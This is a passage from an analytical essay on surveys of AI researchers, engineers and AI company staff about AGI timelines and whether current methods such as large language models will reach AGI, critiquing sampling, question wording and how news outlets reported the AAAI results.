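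Wording can have far larger effects on very small probabilities. Bouchard cites a 2023 survey by the same institute in which the median estimate of the risk of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, and 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples of rare events. The co-author replied that this problem is specific to measuring low probabilities. That seems right, and since few people put the chance of AGI this century anywhere near one in a million, the AI Impacts results are a better guide to how much wording can change a forecast of AGI.

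### Who answers, and when

Who is surveyed can matter as much as how the question is worded. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group of volunteers who made predictions about AI in 2025. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. As Epoch AI reports it, the definition was nearly the same as the one AI Impacts used, but the median was 17 years earlier. Most of the volunteers said they had professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes. People who expect AGI soon have more reason to volunteer forecasts about it. The comparison is not exact, because AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes the same group's question as covering only cognitive tasks, which would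 make an early date less surprising.

Surveys of people who work on AI safety have the same problem. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* covered people at a small invitation-only summit in 2026, and a reader pointed out in a comment that leaders in this field are selected for high concern about AI and, probably to a lesser extent, for expecting AGI early.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raised a similar suspicion, that AI Impacts' respondents may lean towards alarm. On dates, however, the evidence from AI Impacts suggests a slight bias towards later forecasts. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely than average to respond, and those who did expected high-level machine intelligence sooner. Grace concludes that a fully representative sample would have given an earlier date. She also kept the invitation vague, describing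 the survey's subject as "the future of AI progress", so most people could not have decided whether to take part based on their views about AGI.

Opinions also change quickly. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, tracked the AGI dates published by well-known forecasters. It found that most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025, but several, including Amodei and the Metaculus community, moved theirs later during 2025. Everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. LEAP's panel changed its mind less. It has twice rated the likely impact of AI by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity and 9 is a "technology of the millennium" such as agriculture. Among experts who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 in summer 2025 to 8.06 in spring 2026. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89.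 All these answers came before GPT-6 Astra and the other results of autumn 2026, so even LEAP's 2050 date may no longer reflect the panel's view.

Nobody has a track record of predicting AGI, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out, so there is no way to tell whose dates deserve the most weight. The nearest substitute is accuracy on shorter-term forecasts. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy* checked 38 forecasts from an earlier Forecasting Research Institute tournament that had come due by mid-2025. Subject experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall, and both had underestimated AI progress. This is some reason to suspect that LEAP's dates are too late, though people who underestimate progress over three years can still overestimate it over thirty.

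O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for probabilities at all, arguing that it treats them as having privileged knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and divided they are. Grace accepts that there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, but argues that governments have to bet on the future anyway, and that rough guesses from thousands of informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is making the decision. Both points are reasonable, and they support using these surveys for broad conclusions. It is safe to say that most of LEAP's experts think AGI is likely this century, but not that AI researchers expect it in 2047.

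### What the dates leave out

None of these headline questions mentions a method for building AGI. LEAP's 80% is an estimate of P(AGI), and it doesn't show how much of that chance the panelists would attribute to LLMs.

Forecast dates are weak evidence of whether someone believes LLMs will lead to AGI. The volunteers in Epoch AI's account probably include few people who reject LLMs altogether, because half of them expected AGI by 2030 and LLMs have a large head start over other approaches. An expert who expects AGI around 2050 might believe that language models need another 25 years of work, or that they will fail in the 2030s and something else will succeed in the 2040s. A forecast of 2050 fits both beliefs equally well, though LEAP did ask the same panel which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040.

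## What surveys say about whether current methods will reach it

A few surveys have asked researchers whether current methods will lead to AGI, rather than when it will arrive. Each had only a few hundred respondents, while the largest surveys about dates had thousands. Most respondents in each survey were sceptical, but what they doubted varied between surveys, and the systems they had in mind changed a great deal between 2022 and 2025.

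### Language researchers in 2022

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. The survey ran in May and June 2022, about six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The best-known models then were GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, whose fluent and versatile output had revived debate about AGI. Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues since 2019. The published results cover only these 327, who were about 5% of all researchers who met that condition.

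Respondents read a series of statements and chose between "agree", "weakly agree", "weakly disagree" and "disagree", with no neutral option. For one statement, they imagined the computing power and data "that could come to exist this century" and judged whether "scaled-up implementations of established existing techniques" would be enough to "practically solve any important real-world problem or application in NLP". Only 17% agreed, even weakly. But 57% agreed that recent developments in large-scale modelling, such as language modelling and reinforcement learning, were "significant steps toward the development of AGI".

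Because the same people judged both statements, the results imply that roughly 40% to 57% of the sample thought large models were a significant step toward AGI but did not think scaling up existing techniques would solve every important language problem. The lower figure assumes that everyone in the 17% also agreed about AGI. The range is approximate because each percentage leaves out people who called that question ill-posed, felt they knew too little or preferred not to answer.

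The scaling statement was about language problems rather than AGI, so it is an imperfect measure of belief in the strict reading of the LLM path. Someone who doubts that scaling can solve every language problem will probably also doubt that it can produce a system that does all cognitive work. But because the statement covered "any important problem", a respondent who could think of one exception had to disagree, and might still have expected scaling to produce a system good enough for a looser definition of AGI. Michael and colleagues deliberately left AGI undefined and told respondents to use the term as they thought the field should.

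Among respondents who thought AGI should be a significant priority for NLP researchers, 74% saw recent work as a significant step toward it, compared with 37% of the other respondents.

The survey also asked people to predict what share of their colleagues would agree with each statement. They chose one of five bands, from 0–20% to 80–100%, and the researchers averaged the midpoints. For the statement about scaling, the average prediction was 47%, but only 17% actually agreed, the largest gap in the survey. Respondents underestimated support for two rival ideas. Half of them thought that explicit representations of linguistic structure would be necessary for some important problems, and 51% thought the same of strong built-in assumptions designed by experts.

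Michael and colleagues suggest that public discussion of scaling did not reflect what the field as a whole believed, perhaps because enthusiasts were louder. More than a third of respondents had found the survey through Twitter, so many of them were probably seeing that discussion every day. Confident respondents were no more accurate. Those who were completely confident in their predictions were wrong by 20.9 percentage points on average, compared with 18.5 for those who were only slightly confident. An AI researcher's claim that "everyone in the field" believes in scaling, or that nobody does, is therefore weak evidence about the field.

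The sample may even have been more favourable to language models than the field was. Americans made up 58% of respondents but 35% of the members of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main society. American respondents were about twice as likely as European ones to think that a model trained only on text could in some sense understand language (61% against 31%). But that question was not about scaling or AGI, and the survey also had too few respondents from Asia.

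It is hard to say whether the 83% who disagreed about scaling were right, because the phrase "existing techniques" is ambiguous. Today's systems owe much to large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, which developers added two years after the survey. A sceptic could count this as an addition to existing techniques, while a believer could answer that reinforcement learning was already well established in 2022 and that developers merely applied much more of it to language models.

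### Whether language models are intelligent

Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, asked a different question. They collected 303 complete responses between November 2024 and January 2025 from researchers in NLP, machine learning, neuroscience, cognitive science and other fields, most of them in universities. OpenAI had recently released o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. The survey did not mention AGI. It asked whether current systems based on LLMs were intelligent, and whether future systems based on similar technology would be:

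| | Strongly agree | Agree | Disagree | Strongly disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current LLM-based systems are intelligent | 3% | 27% | 40% | 31% |
| Future systems based on similar technology will be intelligent | 7% | 33% | 44% | 16% |

About 71% of respondents denied that current systems were intelligent, and about 60% denied that future ones would be. The share who strongly disagreed fell by nearly half when the question was about future systems. That may reflect some optimism about the technology, but Højer and colleagues point out that people may also have been unwilling to commit themselves about the future.

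"Similar technology" could include new training methods, memory and tools, so the question about future systems is closer to the broad reading of the LLM path than the 2022 statement about scaling was. This may partly explain why 40% gave a favourable answer here, compared with 17% in 2022. But the surveys differed in so many other ways that the increase is weak evidence that opinion had changed.

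The larger difficulty is the word "intelligent". At least 83% of respondents considered each of three abilities relevant to intelligence: generalising to new situations, adapting to new tasks and reasoning. For each ability, between 54% and 59% thought current LLM-based systems lacked it. Only 32% thought they lacked the ability to solve problems in a familiar domain. A researcher could therefore believe that language models solve many problems well and still deny that they are intelligent.

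Respondents also marked which living things and machines on a list they considered intelligent, and more of them chose ants than current LLM-based systems. Ants can't do skilled jobs, so these researchers were evidently not using "intelligent" to mean "able to do a skilled person's job", which is roughly what most definitions of AGI require. Some of the 60% might accept that a future language model could do every desk job and still not call it intelligent. The figure is better evidence of how researchers use the word than of what they expect the technology to do.

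The lists of missing abilities should also be read with caution. Only 53% of respondents marked physical embodiment as something LLM-based systems lack, although ChatGPT has no body. People seem to have left boxes empty for many reasons, so an empty box does not show that someone thought the systems had the ability. This weakens a comparison that Højer and colleagues draw with the 2022 survey. Only about a third of their respondents marked language understanding as missing from current systems, whereas NLP researchers in 2022 had split evenly on whether a text-only model could ever understand language. Opinion probably did shift, but empty boxes are a poor measure of how much.

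Most respondents (62%) thought that no existing test measured intelligence adequately. Tests of generalisation, such as Chollet's ARC, had the most support, at 37%. The respondents answered more than a year and a half before GPT-6 Astra's September 2026 scores on ARC-AGI-3, which would give those who trusted such tests a reason to reconsider.

Most respondents were also not trying to build intelligent machines. Only 16.2% named that as a research goal, and they were more likely than the rest to call both current and future systems intelligent. People who believe in the technology may be more likely to work on it, or working on it may persuade them. Either way, a survey with more respondents from AI companies would probably have found less scepticism.

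### How many people stand behind the 76%

In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, 76% of respondents considered it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. This is the best-known figure on the subject, and it appears in the AGI chapter of the society's March 2025 report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). A panel of 24 experienced researchers wrote the report with some additional contributors. The survey, which was open to the society's wider community, received 475 responses. About two-thirds of the respondents worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research, and just over half were in North America.

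By then developers had released several reasoning models, including DeepSeek's R1, which the report cites. But The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists clear gaps that the panel identified in these systems, including weak long-term planning, an inability to learn continuously and no human-like memory for past events.

The 76% is a share of the respondents who answered the question, not of all 475 people surveyed. The survey covered 17 themes, and respondents chose which ones to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning, 36% chose the gap between perception and reality in AI, and 31% chose embodied AI, which concerns robots and other systems that act in the physical world. If the share who chose the AGI theme was within that range, about 147 to 261 people answered, and 112 to 199 of them, or 24% to 42% of the whole sample,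 would have chosen "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

In a random sample, even 147 answers would give a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, too small for chance to explain a 76% majority. But respondents selected themselves, as AAAI warns in its chapter on embodied AI. This effect can be strong, since 79% of those who chose the reasoning theme said it was relevant to their own research. Questions about AGI may have attracted people who hope to build it, people who are tired of hearing about it, or both. Without knowing the mix, nobody can tell whether the 76% is too high or too low for AAAI's members as a whole.

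The same answer can also reflect very different beliefs. "Unlikely" could mean a 2% chance or a 40% chance. The person in the earlier example, who was confident of AGI by 2100 but gave the LLM path only a 35% chance, could well have answered "unlikely", and so could someone who thinks AGI is impossible.

Other answers in the same chapter show that respondents were willing to discuss AGI seriously. According to The Decoder, 82% wanted any AGI developed by private companies to be under public control, and 70% opposed halting research until full safety mechanisms exist. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that 77% gave priority to AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23% to pursuing AGI directly. None of these answers shows that respondents expected AGI, since people can have an opinion about who should control a technology without believing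 that it will exist.

### How "current approaches" became "language models"

The survey's statement was about scaling up current AI approaches, but several news reports made it about LLMs or left out scaling. These included The Decoder's report, Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* and RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025). TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy* stayed closer to the original wording.

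| Where | What researchers supposedly doubted | Names LLMs? | Keeps scaling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Decoder, headline | "language models achieving AGI" | Yes | No |
| The Decoder, article | "scaling existing AI systems" | No | Yes |
| Live Science, headline | "current AI models" | No | No |
| Live Science, article | "the scaling up of large language models" | Yes | Yes |
| RTInsights, opening | "the current technology of large language models" | Yes | No |
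| TechSpot, article | adding computing power and data to "current AI models" | No | Yes |

Replacing "current approaches" with "LLMs" is the less serious change. LLMs are one of the current approaches, so anyone who thinks scaling up all of them is unlikely to produce AGI should think the same about scaling up LLMs alone. Live Science's sentence is therefore a reasonable inference from the answers, although AAAI asked a different question.

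Leaving out "scaling" changes the meaning much more. The engineer described earlier, who doubted that scaling alone would be enough but expected AGI to contain a language model, would have answered "unlikely" in this survey. The Decoder's headline would then have described her as a sceptic about language models, and Live Science's as someone who considers them a dead end. The survey supports the claim that most respondents doubted the strict reading, but it does not measure what they thought of the broad one.

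The question also becomes harder to interpret over time because the methods that count as "current" change. In 2022, "existing techniques" did not include today's large-scale training of language models on reasoning, but by March 2025 "current approaches" did. If developers add a method for continual learning in 2027, it will be part of the current approach by 2028. A respondent could correctly answer "unlikely" every few years, because each generation of methods was insufficient on its own, even if the language model stayed at the centre of the systems and eventually became AGI.

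Live Science also changed the definition of AGI, describing it as the point at which machines learn as well as humans or better. This is narrower than doing cognitive work as well as people do, and there is no evidence that respondents had it in mind. The article also reported that 79% "of the survey's respondents" thought perceptions of AI did not match reality, and attributed this view to stagnating benchmark scores, the delay of GPT-5 and the success of DeepSeek's cheap models. The figure comes from AAAI's chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*, whose questions only 36% of respondents answered. The 79% therefore represents about 135 people, or 28% of the sample, and the published questions did not cover reasons of this kind.

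That chapter reports that 74% of those who answered agreed that hype was driving the direction of AI research. Some people who rejected the claim about scaling may therefore also have been rejecting the industry's publicity, as O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents may have been when they denied that AGI was inevitable.

### Neural networks and symbolic AI

On a separate AAAI question, RTInsights reports that 84% of respondents thought neural networks alone would not be enough to achieve AGI. The figure comes from the AAAI report's chapter on the diversity of research approaches, so these respondents may not be the same people as those behind the 76%.

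This question was not specifically about LLMs either. It was about neural networks, which include the world models that LeCun's company is building. Anyone who thinks neural networks alone are not enough must think the same of those world models, unless something else is added to them. The 84% therefore includes people who disagree with both LeCun and Amodei, so the survey does not support LeCun's alternative.

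The usual candidate for the missing part is symbolic AI, an older kind of AI in which programs apply explicit rules and logic. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* reports that most respondents thought a lot of it would be needed. The society asked what percentage of symbolic techniques, at minimum, human-level reasoning would require. Of those who answered, 61.8% said at least half, including 24.8% who said three-quarters or more. The other 38.2% said a quarter or less.

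Only the respondents who chose the reasoning theme, about 55%, could answer this question, so the 61.8% amounts to about a third of the full sample. Many of those who could answer studied reasoning themselves. Researchers who have spent their careers on logical methods have relevant knowledge, but they also have a reason to think those methods are necessary.

The percentages are also ambiguous, since they could refer to lines of code, computing time or the share of the thinking that each part does. When Anthropic's models turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check, they wrote the proof and a symbolic program could verify each step. A respondent might call that system half symbolic because neither part could have guaranteed the result alone, or almost entirely neural because the model found every step. Under the broad reading, it would be a success for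 the LLM path because the model did the main cognitive work.

On Metaculus, the median forecaster gave a 95% chance that the first AGI would be based on deep learning. This is compatible with the view of the 84%, because a system can be based on a neural network and still need symbolic tools. The forecast conflicts more with the view of the 24.8% who wanted reasoning to be at least three-quarters symbolic, because it is hard to see how such a system could have a language model at its centre.

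### What the LEAP panel expected in 2026

By spring 2026 the best models were far more capable than those the AAAI respondents knew. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures how long a human expert would need for the software tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time. When the eighth wave of LEAP opened on April 20, the record was 1.5 hours. On May 8, shortly before the survey closed, METR added a preview version of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

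In this wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040. Its summary of the results gives the panel's dates for AGI but not its answers about these factors. Those answers would only partly show whether panelists think current methods can reach AGI. A panelist who named the lack of continual learning as an obstacle would be doubting current methods, but one who named regulation or a shortage of electricity might think those methods would work if anyone could use them.

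The panel's forecasts for METR's measure are indirect evidence on this question. The median expert expected the record to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and gave even odds that it would reach eight hours by 2030. These forecasts imply that the record would double about every seven months at first, rising from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months, and then only about every three years.

Superforecasters expected a much milder slowdown. They predicted 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 and 8 hours by 2028, which implies a doubling every 10 to 20 months after 2026.

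The experts' forecasts suggest that they expected the methods of 2026 to run into trouble soon, which would fit the doubts AAAI recorded a year earlier. But they may instead have expected money or chips to become scarce, or answered each question separately without noticing what the two forecasts implied together. The medians may also come from different people. If the experts did expect a sharp slowdown, they had an early reason to doubt it, because Mythos came within 20 minutes of their end-of-year forecast while the survey was still open.

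## What software engineers and AI company staff believe

Software engineers are among the heaviest users of language models, and AI company staff build them, but few surveys of either group cover AGI. The large engineering surveys mostly cover which tools people use and how much they trust them. The few questions about AGI cover whether it will arrive or whether a company will announce it, but not whether it would come from a language model.

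### The 2026 survey of AI engineers

The software company Notion, the venture capital firm Amplify Partners and the web-hosting company Vercel came closest to the question of method. Between May 16 and June 15, 2026, they collected 1,053 responses from people who build products with AI. Respondents judged several predictions about the next five years. Notion's *We surveyed over 1,000 engineers building with AI* gives these results, among others:

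| In five years | Agree | Disagree | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI generates novel research | 71% | 12% | 16% |
| A lab declares AGI | 67% | 14% | 19% |
| Today's labs still lead | 52% | 17% | 30% |
| Most of the best models are closed-source | 47% | 19% | 34% |
| Most of the best models are not transformers | 40% | 9% | 34% |

The last row adds up to only 83%. Its "unsure" figure matches the row above, so somebody probably copied it by mistake. If the other two figures are right, 51% were unsure, which fits Amplify Partners' remark that most respondents were. The two companies' accounts also differ on how many respondents use open-weight models, which anyone can download. Notion reports 54% and Amplify 45%, so small differences in this survey deserve little weight.

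A company can declare AGI without having built it, so the 67% may include people who expect the announcement to be marketing.

The prediction about transformers is closer to the question of method but still differs from it, because a transformer is a network design and a language model is defined by what it learns to predict. Developers have built language models on other designs, such as Mamba in 2023, so someone who expects one of those designs to overtake transformers could still firmly believe that LLMs will lead to AGI. World models can also be transformers, so the 9% who expected transformers to remain dominant may not have expected the same of language models. It is also unclear how respondents would have classified a model that combines transformer layers with other kinds.

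Even so, many of these engineers don't tie AGI to the current design. Only 9% rejected the prediction that most of the best models would be something other than transformers. If the same people answered both questions, at least 58% (67% minus 9%) expected a lab to declare AGI and did not reject that prediction.

These respondents know more about using models than about designing them. Founders and chief technology officers made up 23% of the sample, and AI engineers 19%. Nearly half of the respondents had worked in software for at least ten years, but the median AI experience of that group was three years. When Notion and its partners asked how they adapted a model's behaviour, 80% named prompting and only 26% named fine-tuning (training a model further on new examples). Their opinions about what today's models can do in a product are well informed, but most of them sensibly said they were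 unsure what might replace the transformer.

They were also divided about their own trade. Half disagreed that software engineering is "a solved problem", and 32% agreed.

### Other polls that mention AGI

In a survey that closed on March 10, 2025, web developers rated their agreement with the statement "We will reach AGI ("real", thinking artificial intelligence) within the next 10 years" (Devographics, *State of AI 2025*, 2025). More than 4,000 people took part. Sacha Greif, who ran the survey, describes opinion as split in *What Web Developers Really Think About AI in 2025* (2025) and adds that many respondents thought AGI was poorly defined.

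The explanation in brackets makes the split hard to interpret. A developer who expected AI to do every desk job by 2035, but not to "really" think, could have answered either way. The statement also included nothing about how AGI would be built.

Gartner, a research and advisory company, has polled technology managers in its online Peer Community on whether AGI is already here. The options came with reasons attached:

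| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Yes, we have passed the line but keep redefining it | 18% |
| Almost, but something is still missing | 45% |
| No, AGI must be autonomous, embodied or conscious | 27% |
| It doesn't matter, because current AI is disruptive enough | 7% |
| The term is a distraction | 4% |

Gartner's page showing these shares has a 2026 copyright notice but doesn't include the poll's date or the number of voters. The voters may not have seen the agents of 2026, and the 18% could be a handful of people. The count of 107 participants nearby is for a different poll, about code-generation tools.

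The reason attached to "no" is that AGI requires autonomy, a body or consciousness. Someone who instead thinks AGI has not arrived because models cannot learn on the job would probably choose "almost". So would someone who thinks the missing part is a better memory that engineers will add next year. The 45% can therefore include both people who believe LLMs will lead to AGI and people who think they will not.

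In a 2023 survey, the toolmaker JetBrains asked developers a question about coding alone. According to JetBrains' *Artificial Intelligence*, three in five developers believed AI tools would radically change their job market, but only 13% were confident that AI would fully write code in their place. They answered before reasoning models existed, and the result is mainly useful for showing that people can expect upheaval without expecting full automation.

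### Why daily use is a poor measure of belief

Most of the well-known figures about developers measure their use of AI, which can rise without their faith in the technology growing. Greif (2026) surveyed 7,258 people and reports in *The Most Concerning AI Risk of 2026* that the average share of their code generated by AI rose from 28% to 54% in a year. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, found in April 2026 that 37% of respondents used AI agents at work every day, up from 14% in 2025 (*Agents on a leash*, 2026).

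Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports that among more than 49,000 developers in 2025, use of AI tools rose while trust in them fell, so use is not a reliable sign of trust. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports that two-thirds complained of answers that were "almost right, but not quite", and 45% said that debugging AI-generated code took more time. Stack Overflow also asked developers why they would still turn to another person in a future where AI could do most coding tasks. The most common reason, given by 75%, was not trusting AI's answers. The question assumed that AI would have this ability, so it did not measure whether developers expected it.

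DORA, a Google research programme on how companies develop software, asked about habits in more detail. DORA's *Survey Questions* (2025) covers how many hours people spent with AI on their most recent working day, how much they relied on it for each of more than twenty tasks, and how much they trusted its output. The section on AI has no question about AGI.

People may also use AI because their employer insists on it. In *The Future of Software Engineering with AI* (Orosz, 2026), Thomas Dohmke, a former head of GitHub, describes technology chiefs at large banks who tried coding agents in the evenings for a couple of weeks, then told their staff they would accept no excuses for not using them. A developer at such a bank would count as a daily user regardless of their opinion of the tools.

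Developers who use AI tools heavily don't necessarily know what is inside them either. In Syntax's *54% AI-Generated and Climbing* (2026), developers and podcast hosts Wes Bos and Scott Tolinski went through Greif's 2026 results. They noticed that respondents had written in Copilot and Kiro as models, although both are coding products that run on models. They also doubted the 49% who claimed to run AI on their own machines. If many developers cannot say which model they are using, their daily use is weak evidence of whether they think its design can reach AGI.

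In the same survey, 72% called AI an integral part of their workflow, up from 59% the year before, and 70% agreed that AI was in a bubble but would outlast it. These answers are consistent, because a bubble concerns what investors have paid. They are also compatible with any view on whether LLMs will lead to AGI. An engineer who has Claude write 90% of her code, for example, can still agree with LeCun that language models will not reach human-level intelligence.

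The samples are not random either. Our World in Data notes that Stack Overflow recruits mainly through its own site, blog and email list. beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey* (2026) quotes Greif's own warning that developers who already use and care about AI are more likely to fill in a survey about it. Stack Overflow also changed its main question in 2026, from AI tools "in your development process" to AI tools or agents "in your role at work".

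### The reasons engineers give

Engineers who write or talk about AI in public explain their views, which tick-box surveys rarely let them do. Many of the doubters begin with failures at work. In the blog post *The Hype Meets the Data* (May 2026), an engineer complains that models give wrong answers with complete confidence and no awareness of their mistakes. Tolinski estimated that AI wrote about 90% of his code by volume, partly because it produces far more than a job needs. He had recently written a project entirely by hand and thought the result was probably more efficient. He also told Bos that everyday software was not getting better.

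Experiences like these are good evidence about the tools of spring 2026. To count against the LLM path, the failures would also have to be shown to come from something that more training cannot fix. Hallucination, in which a model fluently produces false statements, is the strongest candidate, because 61% of the engineers in Notion's survey still named it as one of the areas where agents failed or frustrated them most. But 47% named losing context halfway through a task, which sounds more like a limit of memory and software that developers could improve without abandoning language models.

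Other engineers had been surprised by how good the agents had become. At two gatherings in February 2026, veterans including Martin Fowler and Kent Beck told Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter for engineers, that nothing had changed so fast in their 50 or more years in the industry. Orosz also met an engineer there who wrote Assembly and C for small embedded devices, still mostly by hand, but who had used agents to generate a third to a half of his code since Anthropic launched Opus 4.5. That share was rising. Bos said in June that many people who had been firmly against AI had come to find it helpful over the previous six months or so.

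Engineers who were surprised by the tools' progress have reason to trust their earlier forecasts less. Their surprise is only indirect evidence that LLMs will lead to AGI, because a tool can improve quickly and still stop short of AGI. Laura Tacho, an expert on developer productivity, made this point at one of the gatherings by comparing AI to the space race. People expected the moon landings to lead to settlements on the moon. The settlements never came, but the effort produced progress on Earth. She asked whether AI might likewise fall short of its biggest promise and still deliver plenty of innovation.

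Much of the scepticism is aimed at executives. *The Hype Meets the Data* contrasts technology company chiefs' claims that software engineering is dead with what its writer sees as falling software quality. One of Greif's respondents remarked that AI doesn't have to be able to do your job for you to lose it, as long as your boss thinks it can. In February, Beck, Tacho and Steve Yegge drafted a declaration that ends "We remain skeptical and we remain human". They were doubting the promise that any technology will improve an organisation that has not first dealt with its human problems, though out of context the line looks like doubt about AI. Yegge had written a book on programming with AI.

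A person can think both that executives exaggerate and that language models will reach AGI. Exaggeration makes an executive's prediction of AGI weaker evidence, but it doesn't make the prediction false.

These remarks are anecdotes, and adding more from discussion threads would not make them representative. People post when they feel strongly or have a spectacular failure or success to describe, sites put the most popular comments at the top, and one person can write dozens. Readers can learn from threads which reasons exist, but they can't count the engineers who hold each one, because those who read without commenting leave no record.

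### What 1,171 AI company employees signed

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. According to the statement, the leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research", and there is a real risk that capabilities will then advance faster than people can understand or control them. The signatories included Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen of OpenAI, and senior staff at Google and Meta.

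Signing implies that a person takes this risk seriously enough to want preparations, but not that they think it likely. Someone who gave runaway progress a 10% chance could reasonably sign. The wording also attributes the belief about automated research to the companies, so an employee who thought the companies were wrong could still have signed.

The statement mentions neither AGI nor language models, but these companies hope to automate research with agents built on language models. An employee who thinks this automation is close therefore probably believes that LLMs could do the research that leads to AGI, even if AGI itself is a different kind of system. This belief is weaker than the strict reading of the LLM path.

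Some signatories made stronger claims in their personal comments. Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI, wrote that frontier laboratories are "very close" to AI that exceeds the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a race towards an intelligence explosion, in which AI becomes so good at building better AI that progress accelerates out of control. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, was more guarded, saying he signed to help establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed. Only 76 people, about 6% of the signatories, left comments, and they may well have the firmest views.

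The total of 1,171 signatures doesn't show what percentage of employees believe LLMs will lead to AGI. Those who did not sign may have disagreed, distrusted the US government, worried about their employer's reaction or never seen the text. At Anthropic, where the chief executive signed, some may have felt that they were expected to sign. The statement is good evidence that concern about automated AI research extends well beyond a few employees and reaches the top of these companies. How most of their staff would answer a question about LLMs and AGI remains unknown.

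### Seniority, field and employer

Højer and colleagues' survey on "intelligence", run in the winter of 2024–2025, provides the best comparison by seniority. About 77% of senior researchers said current LLM-based systems were not intelligent, compared with 71% of all respondents. Postdoctoral researchers were almost evenly divided, and about 56% of students called the systems intelligent. Differences this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time.

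In the same survey, more senior respondents judged the tools of the time more harshly. But Højer and colleagues found no significant differences between demographic groups when they asked about future systems based on similar technology. There is therefore no good evidence that senior respondents were less hopeful about where the tools might lead, which is what matters for whether LLMs will lead to AGI. This is a reason not to rely on explanations such as experience teaching caution or older researchers defending the methods they grew up with.

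Answers also differed by field, again only for current systems. About 86% of computational linguists and 73% of those who gave their field as AI denied that the systems were intelligent, compared with about 55% in cognitive science and computational social science. Specialists in language and AI presumably knew more about how the models worked, but in this sample that knowledge did not make them more favourable.

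Differences by employer are harder to assess. Of Højer and colleagues' respondents, 240 worked or studied in universities and 59 worked in industry, with a few in both. With so few from industry, the survey could easily have missed a gap of ten percentage points between the sectors. The AAAI survey, in which 76% doubted that scaling current approaches would yield AGI, was also mostly academic. But if two-thirds of those who answered the question were academics, as in the whole sample, then more than a quarter of the others must have been doubtful too, even if every academic was. LEAP's panel includes both academics and people in industry, but the 80% chance of AGI this century is the median for all its experts together, so it doesn't show whether the two groups differ.

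### Does money explain the disagreement?

Amodei's company sells language models, and LeCun's is building an alternative. Each would lose a great deal if the other were right, so self-interest alone could explain both opinions.

The timing counts against the simplest form of this explanation. LeCun was already speaking against scaling in May 2025, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, which was spending heavily on LLMs. Chollet was working at Google when he criticised them in 2024. Both men were disagreeing with their employers' decisions to invest in LLMs. Money might still explain why LeCun's position had hardened by January 2026, when he had his own company. But he had a professional stake before he had a financial one, since he had long worked on the approach his company now pursues.

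However, people often join or found an AI company because they already think its method will work, so they own shares because of their belief. Owning shares then gives them a reason not to change their minds, and that may be the more important effect of money.

Many of the engineers in Notion's survey run companies that rely on AI, so they have a stake in AI being useful. They have very little stake in the transformer, because 81% use more than one model and could switch to a better kind if one appeared. Only 9% committed to the view that the transformer will remain dominant.

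*Pacing the Frontier* is also evidence against the cynical view that AI company staff don't believe their own claims about the technology, because its signatories asked for the means to slow down the work that pays them. This evidence isn't decisive, since a slowdown that binds every company would hurt each one less than stopping alone, and warning that a product may soon be uncontrollably powerful also advertises it. Even so, it would be odd for more than a thousand people to sign a request for government involvement if they privately thought the technology was about to stall.

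### Does access to unreleased models explain it?

Staff at the leading companies see new models before the public does. If that is why they are more confident than academics, outsiders should become more confident once the models are released. Something like this happened in 2026. The employees published their statement in July, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and some outsiders concluded from that autumn's results that scaling would be enough.

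But people with similar access still disagree. Amodei was more confident than Hassabis at Davos in January 2026, although both run laboratories that build leading language models and could see their own company's unreleased work. Google also works on world models and robots, so Hassabis can be open about which method will win, whereas Anthropic depends on language models. Their disagreement fits their financial interests better than their access, although they may simply weigh the same evidence differently.

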